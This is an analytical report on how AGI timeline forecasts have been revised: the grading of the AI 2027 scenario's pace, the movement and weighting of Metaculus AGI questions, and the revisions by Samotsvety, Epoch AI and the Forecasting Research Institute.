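The authors applied the same method to the takeoff, which fills 2027 in the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They thought this was too early because they expected training compute and the human research workforce to grow more slowly. When they adjusted for this slowdown with the AI Futures Model, the takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

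Observer treated the 65% figure as a reason to expect later dates, but even the adjusted scenario had AI taking over coding in mid-2028, earlier than either man was forecasting at the time.

The authors had expected a pace below 1x. Astral Codex Ten, whose author worked on AI 2027, suggested at publication that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving that quickly. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, also pointed out that writing a scenario step by step tends to make it too fast. If every step gets its most likely duration, some will be a little shorter and others much longer, because a step can't take less than zero time but can take years.

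In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, so he expected slower progress than the scenario, which reaches that milestone in March 2027. If it arrived in mid-2030, it would take 63 months instead of 23, a pace of 0.37x. Taken at face value, the 65% grade implies a much faster pace than that, yet he had moved his AGI date later during 2025. The grade and the later date are consistent if he expected events to stay close to the scenario at first and fall further behind as its claims became more extreme.

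### The August regrading

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would put the Automated Coder (AC) in mid-2027, and noted that 60% would put it in early 2028. The grading led him to move his AC date only one month earlier, because his other methods already gave similar dates.

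The authors changed the set of predictions between the two gradings, so the rise from 65% doesn't show that AI progress sped up by that amount. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Removing SWE-bench Verified probably raised the average, while removing computing predictions that were on schedule probably lowered it. They also skipped a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget because they lacked data, and estimated uplift separately for public models and models that companies use internally. Dropping the old benchmark targets was reasonable because they are of little use for forecasting progress in 2026. But to find out whether progress had sped up, the authors would have needed to grade the same predictions both times.

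The AI 2027 authors called public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds, their biggest error. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no progress, but they thought AI had become much more prominent over the year and wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. One of them later conceded that salience perhaps shouldn't count towards the pace, since public attention doesn't make AI develop faster. Leaving it out would have made the stretched dates earlier.

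The scenario's section on mid-2026 also did badly. In it, the Chinese government brings together the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The authors thought they would probably have heard if this had happened, but noted that they weren't experts on China. The scenario was more accurate in predicting that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. The authors cited an estimate of about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

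By this point in the scenario, the leading company can also protect itself against cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees. The authors didn't think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level of security, because neither was secure against current AI agents. But they judged the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate.

### How AI can be behind schedule and five months ahead

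Less than three months after the August grading, the same group announced that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Both claims can be true, since acceleration can be ahead of the scenario while overall progress is behind it. The pace multiplier covers how far revenue, computing power and other measures have come since April 2025, while the November claim concerns only how much AI is speeding up AI progress now.

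Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that this speed-up was 1.7x in November 2026. The scenario reaches that level five months later, in about April 2027. On this one measure, real progress had therefore taken 19 months to match 24 months of progress in the scenario, which is about 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

The 1.7x figure applies to AI progress as a whole, which also depends on growth in computing power, while the scenario's 1.9x speed-up by the end of 2026 applies only to software research. If software research accounted for half of all progress, a 1.9x speed-up in that half would make overall progress only 1.45x as fast, which is below 1.7x.

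In August the authors still graded uplift much lower than their other measures. By November they estimated that a closely related quantity was well ahead of schedule, largely because of new evidence from inside Anthropic. Either AI's contribution had jumped within three months or at least one of the two estimates was badly off. METR's range for the overall acceleration allows an AI contribution as low as about 1.2x. Under the half-and-half assumption above, a contribution that low would put reality behind the scenario.

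The blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If he is right, AI contributed less to it, and the five-month lead shrinks or disappears. Outsiders can't easily settle this because parts of METR's report are redacted. thezvi accepted that events were now well ahead of the original timeline but worried that some people were overreacting.

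### What outside graders found

The LessWrong post from autumn 2025 graded AI 2027 more generously than its own authors had in February. The post's author concluded that the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about a month late. Much of the evidence came from two tests. AI 2027 predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in late September. The same model scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified, three points below the prediction.

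Commenters disputed both results. The OSWorld score came from a revised version of the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored eight points higher on that version than on the original, and OpenAI's Operator had scored seven points lower. The SWE-bench score came from a setup in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and a scoring program picks the best. The choice of setup can change a score by several points. For August 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80%, whereas the AI 2027 authors gave it 74.5% in their own grading.

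The commenters also objected that a month is a long delay for predictions made only four months ahead. If four months of predicted progress takes five, the pace is 0.8x, and January 2027 in the scenario becomes June 2027. The post's author accepted this arithmetic but didn't think a five-month delay was drastic. One critic calculated that SWE-bench scores were rising by two points a month instead of the predicted three, which is a pace of 0.67x. The AI 2027 authors published a figure close to this four months later.

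A commenter who had been tracking 53 of the scenario's claims returned to the discussion eight months later and reported that SWE-bench scores, training compute and proof of faster AI research were late or still unclear, while worries about cyberattacks and security at AI companies had come early. In the scenario, the security problems come after very capable agents. This is a problem for the pace multiplier, which assumes that events keep roughly the same order and differ only in speed.

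The harshest outside assessment concerns how long a task AI can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses data OpenAI and Google published on how often AI succeeded at their own staff's work. Naam found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The AI 2027 chart implied task lengths more than 100 times longer.

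Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers on tidy test problems, while a specialist might work up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges that the AI 2027 authors had warned of a gap between tests and real work. A constant gap wouldn't affect the pace multiplier, because the prediction and the outcome both use test problems. But Naam found that the gap had widened between June and October 2026. If that continues, the authors could be right about the tests but much too early in predicting the automation of real research.

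### Who chooses the measures, and how hard are they?

Because the AI 2027 authors published their predictions in advance, they had less freedom to choose what to count when they graded themselves. They later released a spreadsheet of the results, and their choice to average by category lowered their grade. But they decided afterwards which time-horizon path to use and which predictions to drop in August. For uplift, they estimated both the starting point and the outcome themselves. They also had no predictions for several of the benchmarks they now consider most important, because those benchmarks didn't exist when they wrote the scenario.

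Grading the descriptive predictions takes even more judgement. In February the AI Futures Project found most of them on pace. AI 2027 had predicted that AI personal assistants would appear in 2025 but struggle to find users. The authors counted this as correct, citing ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had launched with a demonstration of booking a trip. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but acknowledged that the lead was more like zero to two months.

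Some of these predictions were very easy to pass. AI 2027 describes at length how companies train models to follow a written specification, which the authors admitted was already true when they published it. Other predictions were vague. One reader noted that the scenario said companies would update their models "frequently" without saying how often. The reader took this to mean something close to continuous learning and gave the prediction a B or B minus. Kokotajlo replied that continuous learning arrives in early 2027 in the scenario, so it was wrong to read it into the 2025 predictions. The same reader pointed out that companies were releasing their best models to the public after about a month, much sooner than the scenario had suggested. The authors agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it.

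Another reader challenged the claim that AI's ability to help with bioweapons was on track. The authors had based this on safety classifications by Anthropic and OpenAI. The reader said that the companies had adopted these largely as a precaution, and that the underlying studies had tested help for novices, with much less evidence about laboratory work or help for experts.

A more basic problem is that people who doubted the scenario expected much the same from 2025. Suppose a believer gives a prediction a 90% chance of coming true and a sceptic gives it 80%. If it comes true, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the believer only a 53% chance. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought even a hardened sceptic would probably not have expected the scenario's mid-2025 predictions to be much further off than they were. The post's author wished someone had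 written an equally detailed scenario with slower AI progress for comparison.

In February 2026, the authors wrote that even by the end of the year it would probably be hard to be very confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. One sceptical commenter had found most of the scenario plausible through the end of 2026, and expected events to depart from it only at the start of 2027, when the scenario's AI no longer needs human researchers.

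## How have the Metaculus AGI forecasts moved, and what does the movement measure?

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions, each with well over a thousand forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland could explain why they changed their dates, but a change in either Metaculus date may come from new opinions, new participants or the way Metaculus combines forecasts. In 2022 and early 2023, one date moved about 17 years earlier and the other about 26. In the autumn of 2025, both dates moved later, and the date for the easier milestone kept moving later until at least July 2026, although AI was improving quickly.

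### How many curves become one date

On a date question, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus lets them combine several bell curves, which suits someone who thinks AGI will come either very soon or much later. The site merges everyone's curves, giving more weight to recent ones, and reports the median of the merged curve as the headline date.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) gives the weighting rule for yes-or-no questions. With forecasts numbered from oldest to newest, forecast number t gets a weight of

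e^√t

If Metaculus weights date forecasts the same way, and 1,800 people have standing forecasts, the newest 57 forecasts have half the total weight and the newest 186 have 90% of it.

A forecast's weight depends on how many people have forecast after it, not on its age. On a question that gets few new forecasts, a year-old forecast can still have a lot of weight.

The community's date can shift when forecasters join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus, the community forecast for an event falls from 60% to 50% when one of three forecasters withdraws. Forecasters can also "reaffirm" an old forecast, which records the same numbers again with today's date. If a few dozen people who had forecast late dates did this in the same week, the community's date would move later.

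### What the two questions ask

The user Anthony (2020) wrote the question on "weakly general AI", number 3479 on the site. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, didn't have the word "weakly" in its title. It requires a single system to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Silver Prize in the Loebner competition, a contest for chatbots that no longer runs.
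- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages. The early version allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

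The system must also be able to explain its answers or report on its progress in the game. This rules out four specialised programs bundled together.

The second question, number 5121, asks about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists these requirements:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to unmask the machine.
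- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari Formula One car, or something equivalent, using suitable robotic equipment and instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and score at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer.

Again, one unified system must do everything. The March 2026 copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has only the 90% average, so the 75% minimum seems to have been dropped. Without that minimum, the question is slightly easier.

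In *Forecasting AGI*, Ånestrand considered the general question's language requirements the closest to being met, with robotics and coding further behind. Coding has since advanced a great deal, so robotics is now the clearest gap in ability. The weak question has no robotics requirement, and its pronoun and SAT tests are modest by 2026 standards.

The Turing tests and the Atari game pose a different problem, because companies don't design their products to pass them. Companies train their chatbots to refuse certain requests and to admit to being AI, so a judge can identify one by asking for something it isn't allowed to do. A company would probably have to build a special version to pass. It also has little commercial reason to work on the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge.

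Either question can resolve without a public test if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria. A majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts can also resolve the general question. But someone still has to make the statement or call the vote, and when they do so depends on more than what AI can do.

The official arrival date would be the day the successful system and its capabilities were first described in public, even if the system was judged successful only later. A forecaster can therefore reasonably put some probability on past dates.

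### The weakly general AI question

The 2020, 2022 and 2023 values below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the 2021 value comes from *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). Later values come from Metaculus itself. The middle half runs from the date by which the community gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving to the date by which it gave a 75% chance.

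| Forecast made | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | | About 20 |
| February 2021 | 2036 | | |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | | |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | | 747 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 – May 2030 | 1,663 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 – June 2030 | 1,674 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | | About 1,700 |
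| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 – March 2032 | About 1,700 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | | About 1,800 |
| Undated, probably later | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 | About 1,800 |

The latest value comes from an undated copy of Metaculus' question list, which shows 682 comments on the question. There were 565 in October 2025 and 617 in June 2026. At that rate, another 65 comments would have taken about ten months, so the copy is probably from autumn 2026 or later, unless discussion picked up sharply.

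The forecast date has never moved steadily in one direction. It went from 2050 to 2036 in about a year, back to 2042 in the next, and then moved 17 years earlier in about a year. The Decoder thought progress in language models probably caused the last move, but the number of forecasters had also grown from about 20 to 747 since 2020, and newcomers with earlier dates could explain some of the change. Another undated copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, made when the question had 1,523 forecasters, gives a median of 21 October 2027. The forecast of October 2025 was thus a return to an earlier value.

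### The general AI system question

| Forecast made | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Mid-2057 | | |
| Early 2023 | October 2031 | | |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | | |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 – December 2041 | 1,741 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 | About 1,800 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | About 1,800 |
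| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | | About 1,900 |
| Undated, probably later | 8 November 2030 | | |

This date moved almost 26 years earlier in about twelve months, then changed little overall. In July 2026 it was only a year later than in early 2023. It varied in between, and an undated copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), from when the question had 1,499 forecasters, gives April 2030.

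The two dates are hard to reconcile with the site's forecast for superintelligence. In October 2025, Anthony's question page also showed a median of 32.8 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. Counting from October 2027, the date for weak AGI, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2030, three years before an AI that can build the model car. Only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, and they may have had earlier dates than the site's other forecasters. Years before, a reader had raised a larger version of the problem in the discussion of *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, asking how general AI could come 11 years after weak AI if superintelligence was only about ten months away from the first AGI.

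### Why did the weak date move later while AI improved?

Between the end of August 2025 and 20 June 2026, the Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI moved later by 14 months. In the same period, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, partly because time horizons were growing faster than it had assumed.

Much of the delay on Metaculus could come from time passing without weakly general AI arriving. On 31 August 2025, the community gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Linear interpolation between these points gives about a 34% chance by 20 June 2026. If it has not arrived by then, the new median is the date that splits the remaining 66% in half. That date is the 67% point on the old curve, in about May 2029. A realistic curve would assign less probability to each later year and give a somewhat earlier median, perhaps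 around the start of 2029.

The Metaculus community's actual median was 23 June 2028. Ten months without a winner would therefore have justified a later median, so forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic in other respects. The calculation is rough, partly because each curve may include some probability on past dates.

The early end of the forecast distribution fits this explanation. In July 2025, the community gave a 25% chance that the milestone would arrive within about five months. In August 2025 and again in June 2026, it gave the same chance of arrival within a little over four months, so the 25% date became about ten months later between those two forecasts.

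The resolution criteria would also produce this pattern. If AI can already do most of what the question asks, or soon will, the forecast date depends mainly on when somebody tests it or claims success. Better AI then makes little difference to the date, and each month without an announcement pushes it later. The criteria alone can't explain the timing, since they were much the same in 2022, when the date moved years earlier. They may have mattered less then because the abilities still seemed far off.

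The general date supports this reading, because it moved eight months earlier from October 2025 to July 2026 while the weak date moved ten months later. A broad loss of confidence in AI should have pushed both dates later. The passage of time affects the weak date much more because its median was only two years away, so each month that passes without the event rules out more of the forecast's probability.

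The passage of time alone doesn't explain the shifts in autumn 2025. The weak date moved six months later in two months, but the passage of time would account for perhaps two or three of those six. The general date moved 11 months later in under three months, and its 75% point moved from 2041 to 2045, which the passage of time can hardly explain. Either forecasters became more pessimistic or more pessimistic people took part.

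Disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an obvious possible explanation for the delay, though the timing only partly fits. The Metaculus date for weak AGI moved slightly earlier, from 2 May 2027 three weeks before the release to 19 April a little over three weeks after it, and then moved later in September and October. If GPT-5 was responsible, people took time to decide that it was disappointing. Kokotajlo also changed his forecast to a later date in August and again in November, so some of the same arguments may have been circulating on Metaculus.

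The "key factors" that Metaculus users propose and vote on don't settle what the movement measures, because at least some of them are probably labelled with the wrong direction. In the March 2026 copy of the general question, the factor with the most votes was a war between China and Taiwan, which was marked as bringing AGI earlier. AI companies losing their funding was also marked as bringing it earlier, while reliable AI agents were marked as pushing it later.

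The weak question gained fewer than 80 forecasters between the end of August 2025 and June 2026, compared with several hundred in its first three years. This fading attention probably mattered less than it might seem, because the weighting rule gives 57 new forecasts about half the weight. The date could still move, though a small group would determine it.

The same rule makes forecasts from early 2023 irrelevant. Even if all 747 were still in place, together they would have less than a millionth of the total weight in 2026. More recent stale forecasts could matter, because if nobody who had forecast by July 2025 had returned by June 2026, their forecasts would still have had at least a third of the weight. Those forecasts had a median of May 2027 and couldn't respond to improvements in AI, so they would have kept the weak date earlier than it would otherwise have been. The date would then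 have moved later as they lost weight.

The passage of time and the question's criteria explain most of the movement in the weak AGI date up to mid-2026. Forecasters also became more pessimistic for a time in autumn 2025, a shift that was later partly reversed on the general question. In the undated copy, both dates move earlier again, by about a year for the weak question and two years for the general one. This looks more like a real change of opinion, because the passage of time only pushes dates later. Because the copy is undated, nobody can tie the change to a particular release or to METR's report on Anthropic.

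### AGI by Halloween 2023

In March 2023, Leong (2023) asked in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* whether the Metaculus dates were the fire alarm for AGI. The forecast date for general AI had been moving earlier for about a year. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant plotted that date against the day of each forecast and fitted a straight line, which showed the date moving earlier by 5.5 years for each year that passed.

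The participant then extended the line to find when the predicted date would equal the current date, and got 9 October 2025. Each year, the predicted date moved 5.5 years earlier and the current date moved one year later, so the gap shrank by 6.5 years.

Another reader pointed out that the forecast date had drifted later throughout 2021 and then suddenly moved earlier, so a single straight line described it poorly. The participant repeated the extrapolation using only forecasts since the start of 2022, which were moving earlier by 16 years per year. Because a calendar year also passes each year, the ten years left until AGI were shrinking by 17 years per year. At that rate they would run out in about seven months, which put the new arrival date at October 31, 2023.

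The second line fit the current forecasts better, even though its prediction was more absurd. Extending the first line back from its meeting point implies that the community expected general AI in about 2040, although the actual forecast was about ten years away. Extending the second line back gives 2033, which is nearly right.

Other participants objected that the choice of model could determine the answer in advance. One saw a single steep change in early 2022, followed by a nearly flat, noisy line. If that was right, the forecast would stay about where it was, which is roughly what happened. The reader who had noticed the turning point put it at December 2021 and couldn't think of a major AI result from that month to explain it, though several important AI models came out a few months later. Another participant thought the data were too noisy to identify a month, but suggested that chain-of-thought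 prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, had begun to attract attention around that time.

The fitted line measured how fast people were changing their minds about AI, not how fast AI was approaching. The extrapolation would work only if forecasters kept getting surprises of the same size in the same direction. If they could foresee those surprises, they should already have changed their forecasts. Statisticians formalise this as the martingale property. One participant defended the late revisions by arguing that most people had no direct access to the technology until its public release, so they had no easy way to tell a real advance from hype. This could explain a large revision after a release, but it is no reason to expect another one every year.

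Extrapolation fails just as badly when the forecast date is moving later. From August 2025 to June 2026, the date for weakly general AI moved later at a rate of almost a year and a half per year. Extrapolating that rate would imply that weakly general AI never arrives, because the date recedes faster than time passes. But in the latest copy, the date is nearly a year earlier than it was in July.

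## What have Samotsvety, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute revised in public?

Samotsvety, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute have published far fewer revisions than Metaculus, where the dates can change whenever somebody enters a new forecast. Samotsvety has published two AGI forecasts, four months apart. Epoch AI has apparently never given an AGI date as an institute, although several have come from its models and staff. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in 2022 and again in 2026, but it changed both the questions and the panel.

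### Samotsvety

In September 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety answered questions from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Together they gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years. The foundation's definition of AGI required AI to transform the world as much as it would if cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour.

The group combined the answers by dropping the highest and the lowest, converting the other nine to odds and taking their geometric mean. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance against it, so 75% becomes 3. The geometric mean of nine odds is the ninth root of their product. Some members had links to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in risks from AI. As a check, the group also pooled the answers of the five members who had not been deeply involved in the movement before they joined the group. This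 gave a 26% chance of AGI within 20 years and 77% by 2100. The group published no reasons for its forecasts because its members were short of time.

Epoch AI then asked for new figures for its review of AGI forecasts, and Samotsvety met on 21 January 2023 to discuss them. This time AGI meant passing the adversarial Turing test. An AI would pass if at least half of the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the human contestants. Judges might still be able to tell an AI from a human long after it had become extremely capable, so the group asked its members to follow the spirit of the definition.

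| | September 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 11 | 8 |
| Definition of AGI | Transforms the world as much as full replacement of labour would | Passes an adversarial Turing test |
| Chance by 2030 | | 31% (members: 20–40%) |
| Chance within 20 years, by late 2042 | 32% (members: 10–70%) | |
| Chance by 2050 | | 63% (members: 44–75%) |
| Chance by 2100 | 73% (members: 45–80%) | 81% (members: 67–93%) |
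| Median date | | 2041 (members: 2034–2060) |
| Method of combining | Geometric mean of odds, without the extremes | Simple average |

Six of the eight January medians fall between 2034 and 2039. The other two, 2050 and 2060, pull the average to 2041.

The group described its September figures as a bit lower than the new ones. That description is fair for 2100, but the change for the early 2040s is large. A straight line between the January figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about a 50% chance by late 2042, compared with 32% in September. Even for the most sceptical January forecaster, the same method gives about 36%.

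The new way of combining answers can't explain this, because September's rule, applied to January's eight forecasts, gives 30% by 2030, 64% by 2050 and 82% by 2100, almost the same as the simple averages. The change of people might explain some of it. The group said the two sets of forecasters were very similar, but January's had three fewer people, and in September at least one member had given only 10%. If the most sceptical members stayed away in January, the average would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, because the group published only the range of its September answers.

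The new definition could have moved the date earlier or later, since an AI might pass the test years before or after it transforms the economy.

This time Samotsvety gave its reasons. Its members had spent more time thinking, including about whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments. Some still gave a lot of weight to more sceptical estimates, such as those from semi-informative priors, but the group as a whole had moved towards picturing AI progress year by year, allowing for a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Members had also used the latest systems a lot, and they mentioned Microsoft's talks about investing billions more in OpenAI.

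Samotsvety put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%, but later summaries often give it as 28%, a figure that comes from Epoch AI. Epoch fitted a smooth curve to each Samotsvety member's answers and combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds, which also moved the median to 2043.

Samotsvety appears to have published no AGI forecast since, at least up to December 2026. It made both of its forecasts at the request of outsiders, and may not have been asked again. Its members may no longer expect AGI in 2041. On average they gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, and if they removed that 10% and changed nothing else, their median would move to about 2044. AI progress since early 2023 would presumably make it earlier. Lifland, who contributed to the January exercise, has changed his own median several times.

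The group's track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year, so it doesn't settle how much weight to give the old forecast either.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI staff publish their opinions in the newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which carries a notice that posts reflect their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's. Epoch AI attaches similar warnings to its forecasting model and its literature review. People who quote "Epoch's timeline" are therefore quoting a model, a summary of other people's forecasts or one staff member's opinion.

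In its 2023 literature review, Epoch AI used its staff's trust ratings to weight ten forecasts, five from models and five based on judgement. Among the models, Cotra's biological anchors got half the weight and Davidson's semi-informative priors got 28%. Among the judgement-based forecasts, Samotsvety's got the most weight, at 40%, followed by Metaculus's at 23%. The weighted median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts.

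Most of the gap comes from models based only on broad historical patterns, which put a lot of probability on dates centuries away. The two averages also use different formulas. Epoch AI made one substantive revision to the published review, replacing Samotsvety's September figures with the January ones.

It has revised its own forecasting model more often. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates when companies will be able to afford the computation for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It starts with a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's prediction error L falls as the model grows and trains on more text:

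L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that remains however large N and D become. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments. As L approaches E, the model's writing becomes harder to distinguish from a person's. The formula gives the amount of text an ideal judge would need to tell the two apart. Epoch AI multiplies this amount by a factor with a median of 53, because people need more text than an ideal judge would.

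If a judge would need to read at least about a scientific paper's worth of text, the forecast assumes that the AI can also do the science. Epoch AI uses this assumption to estimate how much computation is required, then compares that amount with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms.

The median forecast from Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has moved seven years earlier. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a median of 2036 with the 2023 defaults. In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reported 2033. Epoch AI's page now gives 2029, with a 57% chance of arrival by 2030. The chance of arrival by 2050 rose from 70% in Hadshar's runs to 85% on the current page.

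Epoch AI listed its changes with dates and reasons:

- In July 2023 it made a larger allowance for the fact that its method gives an upper limit on the computation needed. It also replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with an estimate from research on computer vision.
- In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations.
- In October it changed its estimates of growth in spending and algorithmic progress. It had based the spending estimate on the very largest training runs, and now thought that all the significant runs in its data were a sounder guide.
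- In January 2024 it stopped scaling the results as if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century.

The October change probably did most to bring the date forward, because Hadshar found that growth in spending affected the result more than any other input she compared. The old range for spending growth was 34% to 91% a year. The page lists the new range as 146% to 246%, which may be a mistake for multiples of 1.46 to 2.46, since the same page lists historical growth as only 26% to 151%. Epoch AI didn't publish the effect of each change on the date. The 2033 figure is also hard to place in the sequence, because Epoch AI switched off the interactive version two months before Convergence Analysis published.

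The seven-year shift came from corrections and different readings of past data. None of the listed reasons concerns what a new AI system could do, so the shift doesn't count as a response to any release.

Staff members have also published their own forecasts, separate from their groups', and Ege Erdil's show the clearest revision. In Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil's *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue, his median was 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra's was 13 years and Kokotajlo's was four. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), Erdil expected remote work to be fully automated in about 20 years. His median had moved from about 2063 to about 2045, though the two definitions were similar, not identical.

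Erdil based the new date partly on revenue. He estimated that people who could work remotely earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when the chipmaker Nvidia's annual revenue would reach that amount. At a constant percentage growth rate, it would take seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and gave full automation within ten years only about a 30% chance. He also calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could pay for about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

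Erdil's main disagreement with AI 2027 is about whether AI can speed up its own development before it has automated much else. He thought that the need for experiments and real-world data would limit this speedup. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months without much more hardware. In his essay he explains the new date, but he never mentions the 40-year figure or says why his estimate changed.

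Erdil wrote that many of his colleagues expected much faster progress. A month earlier, he had debated timelines with one of them, Matthew Barnett, in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Both have since left Epoch AI. In September 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman gave their own forecasts up to 2040 on Epoch AI's podcast and described the years after 2035 as wildly uncertain.

The institute's people have not all moved in the same direction either. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks the dates predicted by well-known forecasters and finds that most moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. It names Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the Direct Approach, as an exception.

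As an institute, Epoch AI has been more willing to revise its account of how fast AI is improving. It found that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise faster after April 2024. It also helped analyse a survey of forecasts for 2025. Other forecasters can use these findings in their timelines, but neither is a forecast of AGI.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament

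The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. They worked in teams and competed for prizes by making well-argued forecasts. Some questions would not resolve until 2100, too late to award prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring on long-range questions, which rewards people for predicting what other good forecasters will say.

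Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares answers to different questions about AGI from the tournament and a survey held soon after it. One question was when a single system would pass four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Another was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The survey used almost the same labour-replacement definition as Samotsvety's first forecast. The last row of the table comes from the institute's 2026 panel.

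| Question | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: date when an AI passes the four tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| 2022: chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| November 2022 – February 2023: chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| April–May 2026: date when most panelists agree AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |

Superforecasters' answers about AGI in 2022 were not very consistent. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and 74.8% by 2100, which suggests about 42% by 2070. When asked directly in the survey about AGI by 2070, they gave 13%. The survey differed in offering no rewards, involving no teamwork and having many more respondents, but Hadshar also found inconsistencies within it. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within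 50 years. A change of wording could evidently shift these forecasts as much as years of AI news might.

On the four-test question, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38% during the tournament's team discussions, while the AI specialists' spread grew by 35%. Only nine specialists answered, so a few people could have caused the increase.

Samotsvety and the tournament used the same definition of AGI, so their forecasts can be compared. Samotsvety's members gave AGI a 32% chance by 2042. A few months later, the tournament's superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070. Both groups had strong records on short-range questions. Samotsvety's higher figure could reflect better knowledge, since its members had spent several weeks discussing a long report on AI risk, or a biased sample, since people who already found AI important may have been more likely to take part.

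### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth round, from April and May 2026. The typical expert and the typical superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

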